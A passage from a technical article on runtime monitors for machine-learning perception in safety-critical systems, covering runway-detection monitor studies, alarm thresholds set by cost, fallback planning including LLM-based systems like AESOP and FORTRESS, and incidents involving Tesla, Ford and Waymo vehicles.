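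The comparison gives KGFP an advantage, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because it learned from labelled errors and the novelty detectors didn't. A monitor trained on the same labels but using only DINO's features did much worse than KGFP. Replacing KGFP's angle with an ordinary classifier lowered its result only slightly, to 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining YOLOv8's activations with DINO's features and the error labels.

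The table also doesn't show how many images KGFP rejected. A monitor can raise the share of people found by rejecting crowded scenes, where YOLOv8 is more likely to miss someone. Rejecting those scenes may be the right decision, but a car whose monitor rejects every crowded scene needs a way to drive through crowds without relying on its camera.

KGFP's advantage nearly disappeared on the new kinds of image. Even in the images it accepted, YOLOv8 missed about two-thirds of the people on average, and nearest neighbours did better than KGFP on sketches and handmade objects. Zimmermann and colleagues expect an unfamiliar input to either network to raise an alarm, because two random lists of 64 numbers almost never point in similar directions. But the networks' features for a cartoon aren't random, and they may still point in similar directions when YOLOv8 has missed the person.

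KGFP also has to run two large networks for every image. The researchers did not measure the delay, and they suggest checking only some frames of a video to save time.

### Correct answers outside the tested range

Judging monitors only by the errors they catch overlooks cases where the model answers correctly under untested conditions and the operator has no way of knowing that the answer is correct. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety claims apply only within the ODD, so nothing guarantees an answer given outside it.

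Guérin and colleagues' model, for example, still labels the brightened image of a cat correctly, but it is right about only 38% of images at that brightness. An operator who doesn't already know that the image shows a cat can't tell that this label is correct, and accepting every label at that brightness would mean acting on a wrong answer most of the time.

The effect of the black ceiling is less clear. It may make no difference, or it may reflect so little light that the robot can't detect a step in the floor. The alarm is reasonable until someone tests the robot in such corridors. If the robot does well, the developers can add black ceilings to the application scope and to the detector's familiar data, and the alarms should stop.

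Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that fits this approach, in which a set of images is out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it is below a limit the user chooses. Accuracy is measured over the whole set, so one lucky answer has little effect. But the definition can't be applied to an individual image, and it requires labelled examples of the new condition, which nobody has the first time it occurs.

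Developers can instead report both the share of the model's errors that a monitor catches inside the tested range and the share of inputs from outside the range that it flags. A failure predictor such as KGFP may do well on the first measure and badly on the second. KGFP is also a trained model with a limited scope. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 on ordinary photographs to 0.80 on the new kinds of image, so developers also need to check that an input is within KGFP's scope before relying on its "safe" verdict.

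## What happens when both kinds of monitor run on the same task?

Running a boundary monitor and a novelty detector together should catch more of a model's errors than either alone, because they detect different things, but it should also reject more correct answers. The runway study by Dario and colleagues is one of the few that measure both effects on the same images.

### The approach cone

The model's job is to find the runway in a picture from a camera on an aircraft's nose and draw a box around it. Later stages of a landing system would use the box to work out the aircraft's position. The ODD comes from *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). Its core is an approach cone, which limits where the aircraft may be and how it may be tilted:

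| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance from the aiming point on the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical angle of the approach | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Sideways angle from the runway's centreline | Up to 4° either side |
| Roll | Up to 10° either way |
| Pitch | Level to 8° nose-down |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | Up to 10° either way |

The ODD also requires standard runway markings, a fully visible runway, an aircraft inside only one runway's cone, and clear daylight. Cappi and colleagues added the daylight condition because their image generator, Google Earth Studio, couldn't produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. Dario and colleagues checked only the cone, because the images came with position and tilt data but no weather data.

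Only 64% of the training images were inside the cone, which may be due to how they were generated. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) report in *LARD* that they generated each value by adding random noise from a bell curve to the middle of its range, so values could fall outside it. With six limits, even a small chance of exceeding each one adds up. If each quantity stayed in range 93% of the time, independently of the others, all six would be in range only 65% of the time. Dario and colleagues removed the images outside the cone before training.

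Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) later changed the limits in *LARD 2.0* because they judged that the original way of sampling the cone gave unrealistic landings. They narrowed the sideways angle to 3° but allowed up to 30° of roll beyond 4.5 km, tightening to 10° near the runway. An aircraft 5 km out with 20° of roll breaks the old limits but can satisfy the new ones, even though its camera image is the same.

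### Three monitors in series

Each image passes through up to three monitors, and a rejection by any of them is final:

1. The boundary monitor compares the aircraft's position and tilt with the cone.
2. The input-side detector checks the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges against limits fitted to the training images.
3. If the image passes both, the model runs, and a model-side detector (a box monitor) checks the activations behind each runway it reports.

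This order saves computation because the first two monitors don't need the model's output. The model was a small version of YOLOv5, which Dario and colleagues tuned on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated on 1,458 images of five others. No runway appeared in both sets, because images of the same runway are very similar.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The study's measures come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, largely the same team that proposed judging monitors by the errors they catch. Let S be how safe the system remains after the model's answer, and M how much of its mission it completes. Averaged over all inputs,

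safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

residual hazard = S(with a perfect model) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor).

Dario and colleagues treat each image separately, which reduces the three measures to shares of all images:

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
| Model right | Availability cost | Normal operation |

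The top row adds up to the model's error rate. The model is wrong about an image if it misses the runway, reports one that isn't there, or draws its box too inaccurately. A box is accurate enough if the area it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the area the two cover together, which is stricter than the usual 50%.

### Results on ordinary images

The ordinary test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The model was wrong on 20.2% of them. (The reported figures don't quite agree. Each image has one runway and the model found 78.1% of them, so it should have been wrong on at least 21.9%.)

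The first three columns of figures in the table are from the study, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Boundary | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Input-side | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
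| Model-side | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| Boundary + input-side | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% | 19.5% |
| Boundary + model-side | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% | 17.6% |
| Input-side + model-side | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of all the images, compared with 9.7% for the real monitors. The error rate among accepted images, which matters most to whatever uses the model's answers, fell only from 20.2% to about 17.7%.

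The boundary monitor rejected about 453 images, of which about 102 were errors. A random choice of 453 would have included about 92, so the difference could easily be luck. The model-side detector did better, rejecting about 234 images, of which about 88 were errors, while a random choice of 234 would have included 47.

The input-side detector contributed least. When added to the other two monitors, it rejected another 13% of the images, and about 18% of those were errors. The error rate was about the same among all the images the other two accepted, so on ordinary images the detector did no better than chance at picking out errors.

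The combined safety gains come close to the sum of the separate ones, but this doesn't support Dario and colleagues' claim that the monitors complement each other, because monitors that reject images at random rarely reject the same ones either. Three random monitors with the same rejection rates would have separate gains adding up to 10.1% and a combined gain of 8.6%, which are closer together than the real figures of 12.7% and 9.7%.

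#### Why the boundary monitor did so little

The boundary monitor worked correctly, since every image it rejected was outside the cone. But crossing the edge of the cone made little difference to the model. Bougacha and colleagues found something similar with their redrawn cone. They trained a detector to find only runways whose cone contained the aircraft, and it still found 4,632 of 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside the cone. A second detector, trained on both kinds of runway, found 7,808.

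The cone describes the landings the developers meant the system to handle, which isn't the same as the landings the model can handle. Results like these are a good reason to test a wider cone and perhaps redraw the current one, but they don't justify ignoring the alarm in the meantime.

The test also exaggerates how often the alarm would go off in service. About a fifth of the test images were outside the cone, whereas Ducoffe and colleagues regard real airline landings as inside it by definition. The boundary monitor would probably reject far fewer images in service and so reduce availability much less.

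The input-side detector's 19% rejection rate is more worrying. Dario and colleagues give 1% limits as an example, and with those the detector should reject at most 4% of familiar images. If they used that value, the limits didn't hold for the test images, perhaps because 22 runways are too few to show how much airport surroundings vary.

### Results on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then altered the same images in five ways, with extra brightness, fog, random noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The recorded position and tilt stayed the same, so the boundary monitor had no way of noticing. Here are some of the results for the other two monitors, each running alone:

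| Images | Model errors | Errors caught, input-side | All images rejected, input-side | Errors caught, model-side | All images rejected, model-side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 4.1% | 19.1% | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 78.6% | 5.7% | 14.3% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 19.4% | 6.2% | 17.0% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 99.8% | 3.9% | 15.3% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 42.1% | 100% | 9.4% | 21.0% |
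| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 100% | 4.7% | 13.2% |

The input-side detector left no residual hazard in six of the fifteen conditions, but in all six it rejected almost every image, so it had detected the corruption without separating wrong answers from right ones. Rejecting everything is sensible under heavy noise because the model is wrong four times out of five, but under light noise it discards correct answers on 68% of the images.

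The model performed fairly well in fog, so the novelty detector's rejections of foggy images greatly reduced availability. But the ODD requires clear weather, so the developers would want the system to reject those images. The boundary monitor couldn't do this without a weather signal, but the novelty detector did. This is probably the study's best argument for running both monitors.

The input-side detector also missed medium frosted blur, which nearly doubled the model's error rate. The detector rejected about the same share of images as it did with no corruption, evidently because this kind of blur hardly moves the four properties outside their usual ranges.

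The model-side detector, which had done best on ordinary images, caught few of the errors that corruption caused. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the detector's reliance on the network that the corruption disturbs. Another likely reason is that the detector examines the activations behind each reported runway, so it may have nothing to examine if noise hides the runway and the model reports none.

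They conclude that a system should filter out obviously unusual images first and leave finer judgements to the model-side detector. This makes sense for badly corrupted images, but on the ordinary images that make up most flights, the first filter discarded correct answers for 15% of the images and caught hardly more errors than chance.

The study tested only one small model with a high error rate and three deliberately simple monitors, using synthetic images with artificial corruptions. Dario and colleagues left out the dataset's photographs of real landings. A detector built on a large pretrained model might do much better. The monitors may also rank differently in other settings. Guerin and colleagues tested detectors on CIFAR-10 images with altered lighting, and the classifier had mislabeled about 38% of the images that an input-side detector rejected. For a detector that used the classifier's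 features, the figure was about 32%, the same as the classifier's overall error rate.

Even so, the runway study is useful because it reports how much the monitors reduce availability as well as what they detect. Dario and colleagues say the availability is too low for safety-critical use.

### Other tests of combined monitors

#### A drone that looks for people

Boundary monitoring looked much more effective in the flight tests by Torens and colleagues. Their drone stood in for an air taxi that must not land if people are on the landing pad. A boundary monitor checked that the drone was inside a geofence, 20 to 50 metres up and flying at no more than 10 metres per second, with its camera within 10° of vertical. An input-side detector checked the same four image properties as in the runway study. A safety switch trusted the model's output only if both monitors accepted the image.

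They made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins, and deliberately broke a limit on six of them. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Across all flights, the model found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In images taken inside the limits, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct.

The effect was much larger than in the runway study, partly because these limits cover conditions that make a person hard to recognise. A person seen from 80 metres covers few pixels, and a person's shape in the image changes when the camera is tilted by 45° instead of pointing straight down. The violations were also large, such as 80 metres against a limit of 50, whereas many runway images may have been only just outside the cone. A boundary monitor is most useful when its limits exclude conditions the model handles poorly and the system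 sometimes operates well outside those limits.

For the twelfth flight, Torens and colleagues put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge score was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the comparison flights. A threshold between those values would have separated the taped flight from the others. The drone was within its altitude, speed and camera limits, so the problem was detectable only from the image.

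The study shows that both monitors can help, but the researchers tested only one kind of blur on one flight and looked for a suitable property after seeing the data. They don't report how many correct detections the monitors rejected, or any result for the two monitors together, so we can't tell how many correct detections would be lost by running both.

#### A car that stops too often

Guerin and colleagues tested a two-part monitor on a simulated car with an emergency braking system. One part raised an alarm if the image's contrast fell below a fixed limit. The other checked for implausible detections, such as a pedestrian who appeared in front of the car from one frame to the next. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while a problem such as smoke, rain or sun flare affected the camera.

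They scored the same monitor twice, first by counting detection errors in single images and then by what happened to the car:

| Judged by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Whole drives | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks excellent when judged on single images, but over whole drives it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%, because one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. If 6.5% of frames raise a false alarm at random, the first will come after about 15 frames on average, and each run had 220 frames. The runway study judged images one at a time, so we can infer little from its availability losses about how many landings the monitors would interrupt.

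#### Robots in unfamiliar settings

Robotics researchers have tried combining different signals to avoid needless stops. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) tested a robot controller that successfully closed a box in 91% of familiar trials and 41% of unfamiliar ones. Detectors that measured only how unusual the scene looked raised many false alarms in the unfamiliar trials where the robot succeeded. The paper instead runs two monitors in parallel, one that checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent and one that uses a vision-language model. Together, they caught every failure caused by erratic behaviour in this task.

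*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sums a novelty score over a short window, so that it responds to a run of unusual observations instead of a single one. The score is the error of a network trained to imitate a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. This error is small on familiar inputs and tends to be large on novel ones. The method combines the score with a measure of the controller's uncertainty about its next action.

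### When out-of-scope inputs are rare

All of these tests contain a far higher share of out-of-scope inputs than a system would usually meet in service, and most alarms are false when such inputs are rare. In an invented example, 1 input in 1,000 is out of scope, and a monitor catches 95% of those but raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Per 100,000 inputs, that gives 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 2% of alarms are true.

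In general, if π is the share of inputs that are out of scope, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When π is small, the false alarm rate f matters much more than the detection rate d. Perfect detection would only raise the share of true alarms in the example from 1.87% to 1.96%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

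The input-side detector in the runway study would do even worse. If 1 image in 1,000 had heavy noise and the rest were ordinary, it would reject every noisy image and 19% of the others, so only about 1 in 190 rejections would be due to noise.

How engineers combine two monitors also matters. Suppose both have the error rates in the invented example and err independently. If the system flags an input when either monitor raises an alarm, it catches 99.75% of out-of-scope inputs, but the false alarm rate nearly doubles and only 1% of flags are correct. If it flags an input only when both do, it catches 90% and about 27% of flags are correct.

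If an alarm counts only when both monitors raise it, the system will ignore the novelty detector on the hazards it was added to catch. The boundary monitor won't raise an alarm for a hazard that isn't on the engineers' list, so the two can never agree on one. Requiring agreement makes more sense for two detectors that can both detect the same problem.

### Setting thresholds by cost

A monitor can be worth running even when most of its alarms are false. In the invented example, the monitor raises about 53 false alarms for every out-of-scope input it catches. It is worth running if a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, but not if a miss is only ten times as harmful.

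The table compares three thresholds for one imaginary detector, again with 100 out-of-scope inputs among 100,000. The last three columns give the total penalty when a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss counts as 10, 100 or 1,000.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alarms | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 2% | 5,045 | 5,495 | **9,995** |
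| 80% | 0.5% | 14% | 700 | **2,500** | 20,500 |
| 50% | 0.05% | 50% | **550** | 5,050 | 50,050 |

The best threshold depends on how serious a miss or a false alarm is. The common practice of accepting 95% of familiar inputs amounts to choosing the top row without considering this.

Choosing a threshold by weighing misses against false alarms requires an estimate of how often out-of-scope inputs occur, and nobody has that estimate for unforeseen conditions. Engineers can instead calculate how common such inputs would have to be for the monitor to do more good than harm. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold in the top row is better than no monitor once more than about 1 input in 1,900 is out of scope. People may still disagree about whether out-of-scope inputs are likely to be that common, but that is easier to debate than the right value for a distance in feature space.

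The same approach applies to the model's errors. If acting on a wrong answer is c times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the system should reject an answer when its chance of being wrong is above 1 / (1 + c). The model was wrong on about 22% of the images that the runway study's boundary monitor rejected, so on average those rejections are worthwhile only if c is above about 3.5.

The study's published rates also give the total cost per 100 images for several combinations, counting each needless rejection as 1:

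| Option | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | **20** | 61 | 202 |
| Model-side | 23 | **55** | 169 |
| Boundary + model-side | 33 | 58 | 147 |
| All three | 42 | 63 | 136 |
| Reject every image | 80 | 80 | **80** |

Once a wrong answer is more than about five times as bad as a needless rejection, the best option is not to use the model at all. A misplaced runway could easily be worse than that, so it makes sense to improve the model before adding more monitors. But the calculation treats all errors alike, and a box that overlaps the true one by 68% is much less dangerous than a missing runway. A needless rejection also matters little if another image arrives a fraction of a second later, but it is serious if it makes the pilot abandon the landing.

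Needless rejections can be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that has lost track of its position and must choose somewhere to land. A monitor re-examines each proposed site at a higher resolution and rejects any that seems to include a road or a building. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on individual sites, but only about a third when scored on where the drone ended up landing, because rejecting a good site could leave the drone with no safe alternative. If no site was left, the drone would stop its motors and open a parachute wherever it was.

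## What should an operator do when a boundary is crossed?

An alarm is only useful if the system has something safer to do than carry on. Developers usually have to choose that fallback at design time, because there is rarely time to work one out after an alarm. Hodge and colleagues describe an update strategy that specifies the immediate action for each alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the cause.

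For each alarm, the plan should fix the response, the time available and who decides. Here is an invented plan for a driverless truck whose ODD excludes heavy snow:

| Alarm | Response | Time available | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of heavy snow on the route | Delay the trip or change the route | Hours | Dispatcher |
| Snowfall close to the limit | Slow down and leave at the next exit | Minutes | Truck, which informs the dispatcher |
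| Snowfall over the limit | Stop in the nearest safe place | Under a minute | Truck |
| Camera image unlike the training data | Slow down and leave a longer gap while checking other sensors | Seconds | Truck |
| No signal from a monitor | Act as if its limit had been crossed | Seconds | Truck |

The plan includes the last row because a crashed monitor raises no alarms, which looks the same as a trouble-free journey. Often, the monitor therefore sends a regular "all clear" signal, and the truck treats a missing signal as an alarm. That doesn't reveal a monitor that is still running but receives a frozen camera image, so engineers can also occasionally feed it a known out-of-scope input and check that it reacts. A spare monitor is less helpful if it can fail for the same reason as the first. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that duplicate components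 may share software, calibration or a power supply.

### Comparing fallbacks

Abstention works best when somebody else can provide the answer. If a model abstains on an X-ray, a radiologist can read it instead, but the hospital needs enough radiologists to do this. If the model abstains on 5% of 2,000 daily scans, they have to read an extra 100 scans a day. A car can often skip one rejected camera frame, but after several in a row it needs a different fallback.

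Handing control to a person can work even when nobody foresaw the problem, because people can often make sense of situations that are new to the model. According to the same survey, however, intervention gives limited protection if the person lacks the information, time or authority to act. A driver who has been looking at a phone needs several seconds just to find out what is happening. Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves within an ODD, can't rely on an immediate human response.

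Reduced operation means continuing with less risk, for example by driving more slowly. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter. But a lower speed doesn't help a model recognise an object it has never learned, so developers need separate test evidence for the reduced mode.

A minimal-risk manoeuvre brings the system to a stable state in which an accident is unlikely, such as being parked on the hard shoulder. No single manoeuvre is always safe. An immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, and it may leave a car stationary in a motorway lane.

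The choice of fallback also determines which parts have to keep working after a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, distinguish vehicles that must continue driving in a reduced mode from those that only have to stop. They rate each sensor's contribution q from 0 to 1 and combine two overlapping sensors as

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

Two sensors rated 0.6 give 0.84 together (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). If one fails, the remaining 0.6 is about 71% of the original capability. If reduced driving required 80% of the original and stopping required 50% (both invented figures), the vehicle would have to stop. The formula is a rule of thumb and ignores shared causes, such as fog that impairs both sensors at once. Ferreira and Fallahi would model these separately.

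### How much warning an alarm gives

A system can often detect a known boundary before reaching it. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while a driver remains available, sets different handover rules depending on whether an event is known in advance. Before a planned event, such as the exit where the driver must take over, the car must request a handover early enough to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a missing lane marking, it must make the request as soon as it detects the event.

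Unless there is a severe failure, the car must give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over before it starts its own minimal-risk manoeuvre. During that manoeuvre, it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and another 160 metres while braking, so it has to ask the driver to take over at least 520 metres before the exit. This is easy with a map. If the car first detects a strange object 100 metres ahead, it has less than three seconds, which is too short for a handover.

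A novelty alarm usually doesn't identify the cause. The same high score could come from smoke, a dirty lens or an unusual lorry. Smoke calls for a lower speed, a dirty lens needs cleaning, and the lorry may need no response. The first reaction should therefore be safe for most likely causes and easy to reverse, such as easing off the accelerator. Slowing down also gives the system more time to look for the cause.

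### A safety argument for trucks leaving their ODD

A safety argument is a structured case that a system's remaining risk is acceptable, with evidence for each claim. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) works through part of such an argument for automated trucks that drive between logistics centres. The trucks' ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall.

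The main claim is that a truck doesn't cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. It depends on three supporting claims:

1. The truck correctly determines the conditions around it, including the type of road and the amount of snow.
2. It recognises when those conditions are outside the ODD.
3. It then actually carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

Loba and colleagues added the third claim, which was missing from the general template they started from. An argument built on that template could have shown that the truck detected it was out of scope without showing that it responded. They point out that such a gap means the template needs correcting too.

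All three claims have to hold for the fallback to work. Suppose the truck measures heavy snow correctly 99% of the time, recognises the exit in 99.9% of those cases, and completes the manoeuvre in 98% of the cases it recognises. Together, these rates mean the truck fails to reach a safe state in about 3 of every 100 exits.

Loba and colleagues also want the operator to keep testing the claims in service. The operator could measure how often trucks fail to notice heavy snowfall and how many minimal-risk manoeuvres end in a safe state. If either measure crosses its threshold, engineers look for the root cause. The threshold may have been unrealistic, or the engineers may have to narrow the ODD, change the sensors or improve the manoeuvre.

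The example is deliberately small and has no test results. It also doesn't resolve how the truck can stop safely if the manoeuvre begins only after it has entered heavy snow, a condition its developers excluded. The developers could test the manoeuvre in heavier snow than the ODD permits, or have the truck start it before reaching the limit.

The detailed claims also cover only named conditions. To cover unforeseen conditions, an argument would need a claim about novelty detection, and there can be no guaranteed limit on what novelty detection misses.

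### Choosing a fallback after a novelty alarm

#### AESOP

AESOP is a robot control system that uses a language model to decide how to respond to a novelty alarm. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) tests it mainly on drones.

A fast novelty detector runs continuously. An object detector turns the camera image into a short description, and a small language model turns the description into an embedding. The novelty score is the distance from this embedding to its nearest neighbours among embeddings from earlier, uneventful operation. The detector can run nearly 20 times a second on the drone's own computer.

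After an alarm, a larger language model receives a description of the scene and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a nearby field. It either chooses a fallback or dismisses the alarm as harmless.

The larger model takes time to answer, and the drone could meanwhile fly past the last point from which it can reach the field. AESOP therefore plans a route to every fallback in advance and requires all the routes to start in the same way:

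u_i(t) = u_j(t) for the first K steps,

where u_i(t) is the control command at step t on the route to fallback i, and K is the longest time the language model may take. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part of the routes, which usually makes it slow down. Every fallback offered to the language model is then still within reach when the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues prove this on the assumption that the model answers in time and that the equations for the drone's motion are accurate.

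In all 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP reached the fallback that the language model chose. A planner that kept fallback routes ready but did not account for the model's delay succeeded in 23% of them, and one that planned a route only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

These rates measure whether the drone reached its assigned landing area, not whether the assignment was sensible. A separate test used written descriptions of anomalies an air taxi might meet. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

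That version of GPT-4 was also very slow. The simulations allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average in the hardware measurements. At its average speed of about 2.5 metres per second, the simulated drone would fly about 4 metres in 1.5 seconds and 47 metres in 19. GPT-3.5 took about 3 seconds, but it called for a fallback in only 82% of the dangerous cases and also in 28% of the harmless ones. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, but developers still have to measure speed and accuracy on the same model.

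Sinha and colleagues also flew a real drone in a few staged situations. When a keyboard on the ground set off the novelty alarm, the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. When another drone occupied the landing spot, AESOP diverted the drone to an alternative spot, and when both spots were occupied, it sent the drone to hover in a holding area.

#### FORTRESS

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that avoids most of the delay by doing the slow reasoning before an alarm. FORTRESS occasionally uses a vision-language model to find places that fit a general description, such as "empty flat roofs", which takes about 6 seconds. It also uses a language model to identify the kinds of danger the robot might meet, which takes 4 to 16 seconds depending on the model. After an alarm,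 FORTRESS needs only about 1.3 seconds to plan a route to one of the stored places.

The route avoids anything whose description is unusually close to one of the listed dangers. For example, a ladder is acceptable, but a person on a ladder is too close to "worker injury". Ganai and colleagues argue that most dangerous scenes fall into a few broad categories, even though the details vary endlessly.

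They tested this on a four-legged robot in a room under construction, using about ten categories of danger. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of dangerous descriptions recognised and the share of safe ones accepted, so guessing scores 0.5. The table also includes a test on invented descriptions of scenes around a boat.

| Embedding model | Boat descriptions | Legged robot |
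|---|---|---|
| Voyage AI | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The best embedding model for the boat was a poor choice for the robot, so developers would have to test several models for each new use. On the robot, asking the reasoning model o3-mini about each scene directly scored 0.87, nearly as good as FORTRESS's best result, so the main benefit of FORTRESS there was speed.

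FORTRESS also partly returns to checking a list, so the robot may plan a route through a danger that doesn't resemble any of the listed categories. Both systems depend on the novelty detector to raise the alarm.

### Incidents on public roads

Public accounts of the following incidents give little detail about which monitors the vehicles had, so any judgement about what could have helped is partly inference.

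#### Driver assistance outside its intended roads

A driver died in Florida in 2016 while using Tesla's Autopilot on a divided road with occasional intersections, where the company had warned owners not to use it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that carmakers make such systems unavailable on roads they weren't designed for, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017).

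A similar crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. A truck failed to give way to a Tesla whose driver was relying on Autopilot, and the car drove under the truck's trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for contributed to the crash. According to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020), the five-mile stretch of road had about 34 intersections and private driveways.

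A boundary monitor could have helped in both cases. Intersections are permanent and appear on maps, so a car with satellite positioning can check for them before it lets the driver switch the system on. A novelty detector would have been a poor substitute, because an ordinary road with a junction may look much like the roads in the training data.

Checking the type of road doesn't prevent every crash, though. NTSB (2026) investigated two fatal crashes from 2024 in which Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports that both happened on interstate highways and that neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered away. One driver was probably distracted by a navigation system, and the other was intoxicated, speeding and using a phone.

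A limit on speed could have helped in the second crash. Both cars also had a monitor for the driver's attention, but the NTSB found that it missed glances away from the road. The NTSB explains that with partial automation, the driver is responsible for detecting hazards and failures of the automation. The driver is effectively the fallback, and without reliable attention monitoring, the car has no way to check that the fallback works. A novelty detector for images probably wouldn't have helped much, since a stopped car looks like any other car.

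Another US agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is investigating Tesla's newer Full Self-Driving system. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that the investigation began after crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. In 2026 the agency moved the investigation to a stage that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

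Fog is a known boundary, but a car needs a way to measure it. An input-side detector could also help, as one did with foggy images in the runway study. Either method has to alert the driver early enough for them to react.

#### Robotaxis in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that this is the right choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

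Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., and its chief executive later wrote that the reported obstructions had cleared before 7 p.m. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent.

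Asking a person was a reasonable fallback for one car at a dark traffic signal, but it depended on someone being free to answer. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, a car joining the queue will wait 15 minutes. A fleet operator therefore has to plan what a car does when nobody answers, and at what queue length to stop sending out more cars.

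A novelty detector on each car would probably have added little, because the cars already recognised dark traffic signals. A stream monitor that counted confirmation requests across the city, or a boundary monitor that used the power company's outage reports, could have detected the change early. Waymo chose something similar to the boundary monitor and said it was giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could act more decisively.

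In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the autonomous-vehicle researcher Philip Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures.

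#### Fireworks and floods

After the Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco in 2026, heavy traffic stranded dozens of Waymo robotaxis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. One car with passengers drove over a lit firework, but nobody was hurt.

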